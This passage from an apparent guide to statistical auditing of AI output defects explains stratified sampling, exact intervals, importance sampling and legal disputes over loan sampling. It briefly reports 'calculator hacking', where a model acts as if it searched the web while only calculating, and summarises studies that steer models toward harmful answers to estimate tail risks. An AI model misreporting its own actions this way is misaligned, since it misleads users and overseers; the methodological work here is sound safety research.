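These formulas don't require the classifier to be accurate. The estimate is unbiased because the auditor draws at random within each stratum and uses the right weights. A more accurate classifier only makes the estimate more precise.

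### Where to spend the reviews

The auditor can do 2,000 reviews and has to divide them between the two strata. The standard deviation within a stratum is S = √(p(1 − p)), which is close to zero when nearly all of the stratum's units are sound.

One more review in a stratum lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². If that reduction would be bigger in one stratum than in the other, the auditor should move a review there. The best division is the one where no move helps, which means W²S²/n² is the same in every stratum. Then WS/n is also the same, so the number of reviews has to be proportional to W × S:

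reviews in a stratum = total reviews × (W × S for that stratum) / (sum of W × S over all strata)

This is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the example it gives:

| Stratum | W | S | W × S | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.0040 | 227 |
| Unflagged | 0.99 | 0.032 | 0.0313 | 1,773 |

The flagged stratum gets only 227 reviews because it is so small that even a poor estimate of its rate hardly affects the total, while a small error in the unflagged rate applies to 9.9 million outputs. With this allocation, the unflagged stratum still accounts for 89% of the variance. Even if the auditor knew the exact rate among flagged outputs, the standard error would only fall from 0.079 points to 0.074.

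Other ways to divide the 2,000 reviews do worse:

| Plan | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 1,980 | 0.122 points |
| Strata in proportion to size | 20 | 1,980 | 0.114 points |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 points |
| Neyman allocation | 227 | 1,773 | 0.079 points |
| Mostly flagged outputs | 1,800 | 200 | 0.221 points |

A simple random sample would need about 4,800 reviews to match the precision of the Neyman plan. The last row shows what an auditor might do by instinct, and it is much worse than not stratifying.

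To plan a sample with Neyman allocation, the auditor needs the defect rates that the sample is meant to estimate, but a rough guess is good enough. If the auditor guesses that 0.01% of unflagged outputs are defective, a tenth of the true figure, the auditor would assign 576 reviews to the flagged stratum, and the standard error would rise only to 0.085 points. If flagged outputs turn out to be defective no more often than the rest, the 227/1,773 split has a standard error of 0.128 points, barely more than that of a simple random sample.

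A small pilot can lead to a worse plan than a guess would. A pilot of 100 unflagged outputs would contain no defects about 90% of the time. Putting a rate of zero into the formula makes S zero, so the plan assigns no reviews to the stratum that needs most of them. The auditor should use a small positive rate instead.

The formula also assumes that every review takes the same amount of time. If flagged outputs take longer to judge, the auditor should divide each stratum's W × S by the square root of the time one review takes there before working out the shares.

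### Strata from a model's own confidence

An operator without a classifier could ask the model how confident it is in each answer. Models are often badly overconfident, but their stated confidence can still help sort answers into strata, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

The study used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known correct answers, so that each estimate could be checked against the true accuracy. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of them correctly. The study grouped the model's answers into strata by stated confidence and simulated a limited number of human reviews, repeating the draw 5,000 times for each way of allocating reviews. With 200 reviews, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of reviews, 2.46 points when reviews were proportional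 to stratum size, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation.

By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Compared with that, sensible strata helped a little, and equal allocation made the estimate much worse because most answers fell into a few confidence levels and it used reviews on levels that contained few answers.

Neyman allocation added almost nothing here, probably because the strata had similar standard deviations. A group of answers that is 60% correct has a standard deviation of 0.49, and one that is 90% correct has a standard deviation of 0.30. The strata in the classifier example differed far more, at 0.40 and 0.03. An auditor measuring ordinary accuracy can usually allocate the sample in proportion to stratum size. Neyman allocation is worth the extra work when defects are rare and a classifier has put many of them in one stratum.

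### Flagstar's 47 and 37 loans

The need for strata came up in *Flagstar* over damages. Assured's damages expert, Joseph Mason, based his figure only on *charged-off* loans, which had defaulted or were more than 120 days late. The random samples of 400 contained at most 47 of these loans from the larger pool and 37 from the smaller one. By loan value, 88% and 76% of them were defective, and Mason applied those percentages to each pool's losses.

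Flagstar's lawyer suggested that this was too few loans and that Assured should have sampled the charged-off loans as a separate stratum. Lipshutz, the sampling expert, replied that the sample still gave the best available estimate, but he agreed that a smaller number could widen the margin of error. Rakoff was "not persuaded" that strata were necessary. He added that even if they were, Mason's evidence was reliable enough, because Mason had testified that Assured would get all its money back under a wide range of defect rates.

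Flagstar's criticism of the numbers had some merit. If we treat the loans as equal in size, the margins of error are about nine points for the 47 loans and 14 for the 37, well above the five points that Lipshutz had planned for each pool. Mason also admitted that he had counted eleven loans in the smaller pool's sample that were not yet charged off on the date he used.

Rakoff's second reason is the convincing one. In Mason's model, the repurchases would have left each trust with more than $20 million to spare, so a somewhat lower defect rate would not have changed what Flagstar owed Assured. If damages had changed with every percentage point in the defect rate, he would have needed a better reason.

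Getting an estimate for charged-off loans would not have taken much work, since payment records show which loans they are. The larger pool had roughly 1,175 of them, if the sample is representative, and a random draw of about 290 would have given a margin of error of five points. Lipshutz would have needed to draw around 2,500 files from the whole pool to get that many charged-off loans.

### A separate sample for each group of loans

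The precision of a subgroup's estimated defect rate depends on how many units from that subgroup are in the sample. An operator that wants a rate for each of ten languages, to within five percentage points, needs about 384 reviews per language, or 3,840 in total, even if 95% of its traffic is in English. Sampling equal numbers from every stratum, which worked so poorly in the GPT-5.5 experiment, is reasonable when the operator needs a separate estimate for each stratum.

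The Federal Housing Finance Agency faced this problem on a large scale in *FHFA v. JPMorgan* (2012), in which it sued banks on behalf of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies had bought bonds from 449 securitizations. According to Orrick, about 1.1 million loans backed the bonds. Before anyone had re-underwritten the sampled loans, the banks asked Judge Denise Cote to exclude the agency's sampling plan.

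The plan came from Charles Cowan, a former chief statistician of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, who used much the same design in many of these suits. In *National Credit Union Administration Board v. RBS Securities, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas described the design and listed Cote among the judges who had found it reliable. Cowan divided each group of loans into four strata by the borrower's credit score and drew 25 loans at random from each, with backups in case files were missing. This gave 100 loans per group and a margin of error of ten percentage points.

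According to later rulings that cite Cote's decision, the objections included the ten-point margin, missing files, groups that mixed loans from several lenders, and Cowan's failure to say how he would extrapolate. Cote let the plan go ahead because she held that the objections at most affected how much weight the evidence deserved.

The same dispute arose in Massachusetts a year later. MassMutual, an insurer, had paid about $2 billion for bonds backed by 99 groups of loans, and it said the sellers had misrepresented how risky the loans were. In *Massachusetts Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Residential Funding Company, LLC*, Saris (2013) described Cowan's plan to draw 100 loans from each group, or 9,900 of the 278,609 files, each taking two to three hours to review. A single random sample of 9,900 would have given the average rate across all the groups to within about one percentage point,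 but it might have included only a handful of files from each of the smaller groups.

The sellers objected to basing the strata on credit scores. Judge Saris replied that strata could not increase the margin of error, and that the sellers had given no persuasive reason why credit scores were a poor choice. A week earlier, in *Allstate Insurance v. Countrywide Financial Corp*, Pfaelzer (2013) had reached the same conclusion about Cowan's design in six suits against Countrywide.

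The judges were right about this design because each stratum held a quarter of the loans and supplied a quarter of the sample, and a stratified sample in proportion to size is almost never less precise than a simple random one. But their conclusion does not hold for stratified samples in general, as equal allocation in the GPT-5.5 experiment shows, so neither ruling justifies a sample that is mostly flagged outputs.

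The credit-score strata also had little effect on precision, despite the argument about them. If the defect rates in the four strata were 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, stratifying would cut the margin of error only from 9.8 points to 9.5. The rates would have to differ far more between strata for the gain to be important.

The sellers' best objection was that 57 of the 99 groups held loans from several lenders, whose lending standards may have differed. In one deal, which MassMutual dropped, the offering document named three lenders but described the standards of only two, so the seller could hardly have misrepresented the third's. If a promise covers only a fifth of a group, a sample of 100 has about 20 relevant loans and a margin of error of around 22 points. Saris left this issue open until the expert had looked at the promises in each case. Pfaelzer said the samples were too small to show the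 defect rates of individual lenders. Cowan could have stratified by lender, but he would have needed many more files.

A smaller dispute concerned loans with no recorded credit score. Cowan planned to put them in the lowest stratum because, in his experience, a missing score suggested careless lending. Saris noted that Cowan hadn't clearly explained the basis for this. Putting a loan in an odd stratum affects only precision, provided the weights match the actual size of each stratum, so it hardly matters whether Cowan was right. Richard Green, another expert in the Countrywide suits, planned to exclude loans without a score. This is a more serious problem, because weighting can't correct for loans that had no chance of being selected.

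### Results without weights

Suppose the auditor with 2,000 reviews finds 45 defects in the 227 flagged outputs and two in the 1,773 unflagged ones. The weighted estimate is

0.01 × 45/227 + 0.99 × 2/1,773 = 0.31%

Dividing all 47 defects by all 2,000 reviews gives 2.35%, nearly eight times the true rate. This error is easy to make because a spreadsheet with one row per review produces that figure by default.

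The weights also make some verdicts count more than others. Each defect in the unflagged sample adds 0.056 percentage points to the estimate, about 13 times as much as one in the flagged sample. If a reviewer wrongly calls one unflagged output defective, the estimate rises from 0.31% to 0.37%. A second reviewer should therefore check every defect the first reviewer finds in the unflagged sample, and a sample of the unflagged outputs the first reviewer cleared.

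Pfaelzer excluded one of Cowan's proposed estimates in the Countrywide suits because of how it weighted the loans. Besides the samples for each group, Cowan proposed to estimate a defect rate for all of Countrywide's securities from 2005 to 2007 by combining 9,052 loans behind the securities in the lawsuits with 1,040 loans from 20 other deals. Almost 90% of the sample came from securities that investors had chosen to sue over, and Pfaelzer reasoned that they had probably chosen the worst ones.

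By Countrywide's count, only about 400,000 of the 2.2 million loans, or 18%, were behind those securities. If 60% of these loans and 30% of the others were defective, the combined sample would give a defect rate of 57% without weights, while the correct rate would be about 35%.

But a statistician can fix this by treating the two kinds of securities as strata and weighting them at 18% and 82%. Pfaelzer acknowledged in a footnote that each sample was representative of its own part, which is all the weighted formula requires. Her criticism of how Cowan had applied his method was stronger. With this weighting, nearly all the uncertainty would come from the 1,040 loans, which came from just 20 deals whose defect rates might differ greatly. Countrywide's expert simulated one case in which the margin of error was 22 points instead of Cowan's ten.

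AI evaluations have the same weakness when they concentrate on difficult cases. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer designed to detect unsupported claims. Six AI models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, and the scorer flagged answers that asserted facts about them. Crayton measured the scorer's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that contained an unsupported claim, using another AI model's judgments as the reference.

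One audit deliberately included many difficult responses. With a neutral follow-up prompt to reconsider, the scorer's precision was .667 on 81 of these responses, compared with .958 (23 of 24 flags correct) in a representative audit of 48 responses per prompt. With a prompt called "Authority", precision was .633 in the first audit and .966 in the second.

With only 24 flags, the .958 has a 95% interval of .80 to .99. "Representative" here also means that each of the six models counts equally, which is unlikely to match real traffic. Still, a developer could quote .96 and a critic .67 for the same scorer, each with data to support it. Hard cases are the right place to look for failures, but the auditor can turn them into an overall rate only by drawing them at random and knowing how common they are in the population.

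### Strata chosen after the results

An auditor can also weight a simple random sample after drawing it. If 1.5% of the sampled outputs are in Portuguese but only 1% of the population is, the auditor can correct this chance imbalance by giving the Portuguese outputs less weight. Statisticians call this *post-stratification*, and it is legitimate if the auditor chose to weight by language before seeing which outputs were defective.

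Suppose instead that a developer already has the results. A random sample of 2,000 outputs contains six defects, a rate of 0.30%. The developer notices that five of the six are among 30 Portuguese outputs, although a sample of this size should contain only about 20. Weighting by language now gives

0.01 × 5/30 + 0.99 × 1/1,970 = 0.22%

This lowers the defect rate by more than a quarter, and the arithmetic is correct. But if each trait covers 1% of the population, about one in 50 will be this over-represented in the sample by chance. A developer who searches through enough languages, topics and times of day can find a trait that happens to lower the rate, and will not mention the traits that would have raised it.

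Searching many subgroups for high defect rates can produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 subgroups that are no different from the rest, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual. An unusually high defect rate in Portuguese outputs, for example, is a good reason to draw a fresh sample of them, and the auditor should estimate the rate from that sample.

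The same rule applies to a classifier. Its developers can train it on last month's reviews, but if they retrain it on this month's verdicts and use the new scores to form this month's strata, they are defining the strata using defects they already know about.

The courts were fairly lenient about a similar choice. Cowan told Saris that he would try several extrapolation methods, perhaps as many as 20, once he had the re-underwriting results, and he wrote in his report that he would pick the one with the smallest margin of error. The sellers' expert, Arnold Barnett, objected that the stratified design had already committed Cowan to a formula. Saris allowed Cowan's approach as long as the method he chose was reliable, and Pfaelzer noted that neither side had offered expert evidence about when to choose a method.

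Barnett had the better argument. The smallest of 20 estimated margins will tend to be too small, because some come out low by luck, although choosing it is less harmful than choosing the most convenient defect rate. An auditor can avoid the dispute by writing down the strata, their weights and the formula before the first review.

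## Estimating rare defects

In the stratified audit, the reviewer found two defects among 1,773 unflagged outputs. The usual formula gives a defect rate of 0.11% for that stratum, plus or minus 0.16 percentage points, so the interval starts below zero. If the reviewer had found no defects, the formula would have given a margin of zero, wrongly implying that 1,773 clean reviews were enough to prove that 9.9 million outputs contained no defects.

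### An interval that works near zero

The usual formula assumes that the sample's defect rate varies symmetrically around the true rate, in a bell curve. That is roughly right when a sample contains dozens of defects. When it contains two or three, the count can be far too high by chance, but it can't be far too low because it can't fall below zero. The formula also estimates the chance variation from the sample's own rate, so a sample with no defects produces an interval of zero width. If the true rate is 0.1% and the auditor reviews 1,000 outputs, about 37% of such samples will contain no defects, and the "95%" interval will include the true rate only about 63% of the time.

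*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against testing language models with bell-curve intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bootstrap intervals, the kind used for the 42 oil platform photographs, also performed poorly in its comparison.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, or exact interval, avoids the bell curve. It uses the same binomial formula as the hospital's pass rule, but runs it backwards to ask which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed count. If the sample contains k defects, the two ends of the 95% interval are the rates at which

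P(k or fewer defects) = 2.5%, for the upper end

P(k or more defects) = 2.5%, for the lower end

In a spreadsheet, the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k) and the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1). If the sample has no defects, the lower end is zero.

For two defects in 1,773, the exact interval runs from 0.014% to 0.41%. The hospital's interval of 0.3% to 2.5%, for four wrong answers in 400, was also exact. The usual formula would have given 0.02% to 1.98%, which just excludes the 2% rate that alarmed the hospital.

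The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is a little wider than it needs to be. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. The exact interval, like the usual formula, assumes independent draws.

### What a clean sample proves

Someone who wants to show that defects are rare only needs an upper limit, so the whole 5% chance of error can go on that side. If the true rate is p, the chance of n reviews without a defect is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

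(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. No defects in 3,000 reviews means a rate of at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. (Software that reports a two-sided interval will give 3.7/n, because it keeps 2.5% for the lower side.)

Here is what clean samples of different sizes leave open for a chatbot with a billion uses, if a reviewer reads 480 outputs a day:

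| Clean reviews | Highest rate still plausible | Defects that rate means in a billion uses | Working days for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 63 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 625 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,250 |

A defect rate of 1 in 100,000 is negligible if the defect is a muddled sentence, but if the defect is a fatal dose, a billion uses would produce about 10,000 fatal doses. For a 95% chance of no defects in a billion uses, the true rate must be below about 1 in 20 billion. Showing that by the rule of three would require reviewing about 60 billion outputs without finding a defect.

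As with the hospital's zero-defect rule, a system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A model with a true defect rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit in the second row, would get through 30,000 reviews without a defect only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000. A plan can allow for a few defects, but it then needs more reviews to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000: about 47,000 if it allows one defect and 63,000 if it allows two. The auditor has to choose a plan in advance rather than extend the sample each time a defect turns up.

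Stratified sampling does not by itself reduce the number of reviews that the rule of three requires. Suppose a filter flags 1% of outputs and the auditor wants to show that the overall defect rate is below 1 in 10,000. The unflagged 99% could contain nearly all the defects, so the auditor still needs to review about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no defects, unless there is separate evidence about how many defects the filter misses.

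### The 101 Grok images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualized images of children in its random sample of 20,000 Grok images. The exact 95% interval for that count is about 82 to 123, or 0.41% to 0.61% of the sample. Across all 4.6 million images, that is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, a range that includes the published estimate of 23,338. The usual formula gives almost the same range because a count of 101 is large enough for its bell-curve approximation to be accurate.

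The margin is about 20% of the estimate, compared with about 1% for the Center's estimate of all sexualized images.

Neither margin allows for labelling errors. The table that The Decoder reproduces describes the 101 images as showing "likely children" and the analysis as AI-assisted. Nearly 12,900 other sexualized images in the sample did not get that label. If the analysis mislabelled even one in 200 sexualized adults as a child, about 60 of the 101 would be errors. If it missed children who looked older, the true count would be higher. Either mistake could easily be larger than the sampling error.

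### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known published figures for something this rare in chatbot traffic are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

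The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first row at about 560,000 people and each of the others at 1.2 million, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. On these estimates, between 1.2 million and three million people fall into at least one category.

OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. It also says that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low rates, and that its detection system will produce some false alarms if it is to catch enough of the real cases. The post gives no sample size or confidence interval, but sampling error is probably a smaller problem than detection errors. By the relative-margin formula from the *Concord* dispute, about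 550,000 randomly chosen users would be enough to measure a rate of 0.07% to within a tenth of its value, and a company with 800 million users can screen that many automatically.

The second row also mixes two definitions. Its user figure includes only explicit signs, while its message figure also includes implicit ones, so dividing messages by users would not show how many such messages each person sends.

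These rates measure how common distress is among users, not how often the replies are bad, which would be the defect rate. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in the first two categories and about 80% in the third, but it did not publish the rates before or after the update. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also published a 92% compliance score on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Multiplying the other 8% by the number of distressed users would not give a valid estimate of defects, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to go wrong.

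### Replaying a million conversations

A developer can collect a large sample before release by having the new model reply to messages from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI randomly samples users' conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

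This is ordinary random sampling on a large scale, so the rule of three still applies. The team predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would appear in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, which is the upper limit the rule gives when 100,000 reviews find no defects. OpenAI's companion post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

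The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for rates this low. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They helped mainly in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, and were more accurate than that assumption in eight of them.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain the gap, since even two cases in a sample of 100,000 give an exact upper confidence limit of only about 7 per 100,000. The main cause was that the replay did not reproduce the live system closely enough. The method depends on the replay matching real use, and a confidence interval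 does not reflect any mismatch between them.

Categories with no cases caused a smaller problem, because an actual rate can't be divided by a predicted rate of zero. The team added half a case to each count and one to each sample size, so zero in 100,000 became about 1 in 200,000. This makes the comparison possible, but the half case is a convention, not evidence that the behavior occurs.

### Sampling from a more harmful model

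*Importance sampling* produces more defects to study by drawing from a different source in which they are common. It then weights each result to undo the change. If p(x) is the chance that the real system produces output x, and q(x) is the chance that the substitute does, then

weight of x = p(x) / q(x)

estimate = (sum of the weights of the defective outputs) / (number of outputs drawn)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The auditor then alters the model so that half its answers are harmful, which makes each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. Now 500 tries produce about 250 harmful answers, and each is given a weight of 1/5,000 to correct for the change. The estimated rate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's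 true rate.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with alternatives on three very small language models. They generated eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish word fragments, and asked how often a model would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. Each method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

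Both versions of importance sampling searched for inputs that made the token more likely. The version that adjusted each position in the text separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that changed the text step by step, accounting for interactions between its parts, did better on the larger ones.

The main alternative to importance sampling needed no examples of the rare event. It split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, as if the two were independent. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of those that would produce the token. Importance sampling performed better.

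*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes that ranking look less secure. With the same models and text, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that produced them. Recombining states never gave zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. The true probabilities are unknown in a real audit, so the adjustment probably made importance sampling look more reliable than it would be in practice.

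Parulekar and Liu also showed that the best method depends on whether underestimating or overestimating is worse. When they penalized underestimates heavily, recombining states beat their own, less biased method. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the estimate that tends to be too high.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers rather than single tokens, using 313 harmful questions and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, an AI judge rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. After 10,000 tries per question, 74% of the questions had received at least one answer rated harmful. Some of that increase may come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000,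 about 63% of questions that received only safe answers would appear to have received a harmful one.

The team built the substitute by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and safe examples, then adding the difference to its activity as it wrote. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they weakened this change, for instance by returning to the original model after the first part of an answer. Estimates from 1,000 answers per question generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across the study, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

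That check covers only part of the range. The comparison left out questions for which the 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful one, so it can't show whether estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are right. Some of the published estimates are much lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Even at 1 in 1,000, the 10,000 answers are a rough guide, since ten harmful ones give an exact interval from 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. (Angell and colleagues print the upper end as 1.8 per 10,000, which must be a slip because it is below the estimate.)

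Importance sampling depends on the substitute model producing every important kind of defect reasonably often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failure to do this "under-coverage". Suppose half of the harmful answers in the earlier example are recipes and half are threats, and the substitute model writes recipes half the time but threats only once in 100,000 tries. Recipes then have a weight of 1/10,000, and threats have a weight of 5. In 99.5% of audits with 500 tries, no threat appears, and the estimate is near 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single threat pushes the estimate above 1%, about 100 times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over many audits, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. The usual check doesn't reveal the problem, because the 250 or so recipes all have similar weights and therefore give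 a narrow interval.

The method also requires the probability that each model assigns to a given text, so an outside auditor who can only send questions and read answers can't calculate the weights. It estimates the rate for only one question at a time, and that rate can depend heavily on wording. When Grok-3 reworded each question 25 ways, without trying to trick the models, the rate often changed by orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate went from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. Estimating a rate for the whole service therefore requires a random sample of users' questions in their original wording.

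### Reaching a rare failure in steps

An auditor without access to the model's internals can sometimes break a rare event into a series of likelier ones. Suppose the failure is an absurdly long answer that wastes computing power. The auditor sends 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest answers. Small changes to those ten produce 100 new prompts, all with answers at least as long as the shortest of the ten. The auditor again keeps the longest ten, and so on. Each round reaches an event ten times as rare. If 30 of the 100 prompts pass the failure threshold after three rounds, the estimate is

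0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 30/100 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this technique on ten open-weight models, and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the rates of very long answers with as few as 200 prompts. Parulekar and Liu's own method uses the same idea on a model's internal states.

The technique requires a score that rises gradually towards the failure, and length is ideal for that. If a model leaks a password only when it sees one exact phrase, there are no near-leaks for the score to detect, so the intermediate steps don't help find the failure. The small changes must also reach every region where failures occur, or the estimate will be too low.

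The prompts limit the result even more. Eshra and colleagues generated them by converting random numbers into tokens, so the population of prompts is precisely defined but bears little resemblance to what people type. They say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behavior happens in use.

### Extrapolating from the worst questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a test too small to contain any. They first measured the chance that the model would answer each test question harmfully. These chances vary enormously, and a few questions usually account for most of the danger. A deployment with 100 times as many questions will include some that are more likely to get a harmful answer than any in the test. The team forecast how much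 more likely by extrapolating from the pattern among the ten riskiest test questions.

If a question has a chance p of a harmful answer, its score is

score = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line once the scores are high enough. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

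Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the chance of harm reaches 1 in 10,000 for the worst 1% of questions and 1 in 1,000 for the worst 0.1%. The value of −ln p has then fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. A straight line in the scores means another drop of a quarter each time questions become ten times as rare:

| Share of questions | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
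| Worst 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst score among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have missed by more than 3,000-fold on average.

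Most of these tests tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The errors were much lower in a smaller test that sampled full answers and searched them for keywords.

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test and that future questions come from the same population. Ten points provide little evidence about the first assumption, especially if the test included no questions of the kind that cause the worst failures. Attackers violate the second by changing their questions once they learn what works. The team tested forecasts no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the data, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses means extrapolating by six.

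Angell and colleagues later applied the same branch of statistics to their more direct estimates of harm, and their forecasts closely matched the results. But the test was fairly easy, because they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into 30% for the forecast and 70% to check it, so nearly every rewording in the second group had another version of the same question in the first. Forecasting for questions on new subjects would be harder.

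### When to count known cases

If a model has given three people a fatal dose, the operator should investigate those three cases whatever the rate. Random sampling is a poor way to find such cases. In its post, OpenAI likewise prefers targeted tests to replayed conversations for severe risks with low prevalence. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to sample a rare behavior in the forms it is likely to take. Likely examples are more useful for deciding what to fix first than a red team's most extreme prompt, which may reveal a failure that no user would ever trigger.

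Confirmed cases also set a minimum for the number of defects. If an operator verifies 12 dangerous doses among a billion answers, and a random sample of 30,000 of those answers has none, then the billion answers contain at least 12 dangerous doses and, with 95% confidence, at most about 100,000. That range is wide, but it is more informative than the 12 cases or the clean sample alone.

Comparing the defects found by two separate methods can sometimes narrow the estimate of the total. Suppose users report 40 confirmed cases and a search of the logs finds 50, with 20 cases appearing in both. The search found half of the reported cases. If it is equally good at finding unreported ones, its 50 cases are about half of the total, which would be around 100. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, as they often will.

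A count of known cases is a poor measure of change. Reports may double because the model got worse, because more people used it, or because a newspaper told readers where to complain. An operator who wants to claim that an update made a model safer needs a defect rate measured the same way before and after the update, or at least results from the same search run on the same number of outputs.

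## Settling disagreements between reviewers

Every rate in the earlier examples depends on reviewers recognizing defects, but two qualified reviewers often disagree about whether the same item is defective. In *Flagstar*, sampling error was less than five percentage points in each pool, while the choice of expert could change the defect rate by more than 70 points.

### Two experts and 606 loans

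Flagstar's expert, John Griggs, did not review the sample afresh. He started from the 606 loans that Walzak, Assured's expert, had called defective, and set aside about 480 because the borrowers had repaid them or were up to date. He sorted the other 126 like this:

| Griggs's verdict | Loans |
|---|---|
| Materially defective, as Walzak found | 3 |
| A real problem, but curable or immaterial | 67 |
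| Walzak was wrong | 13 |
| Not rated, because a later "life event" such as divorce explained the default | 43 |

These verdicts can support very different defect rates. If Griggs was right to uphold three of the 126, and Walzak was right about the 480 he never assessed, then 483 of the 800 loans were defective, or 60%. If instead three in every 126 loans on her whole list were defective, the total was about 14, or less than 2% of the 800.

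Walzak's sample included 19 loans that Assured had checked before insuring the deals. All 19 had passed the earlier review, but Walzak failed 17 of them. Rakoff's opinion explains much of the gap. The two reviews applied different standards to different information. The earlier reviewers did not look for fraud, and they could ask Flagstar for missing papers, which cleared nearly all of the loans they had at first marked as seriously defective. Walzak did look for fraud, and she could not ask Flagstar for anything during the lawsuit.

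### Missing papers, later payments and a confusing form

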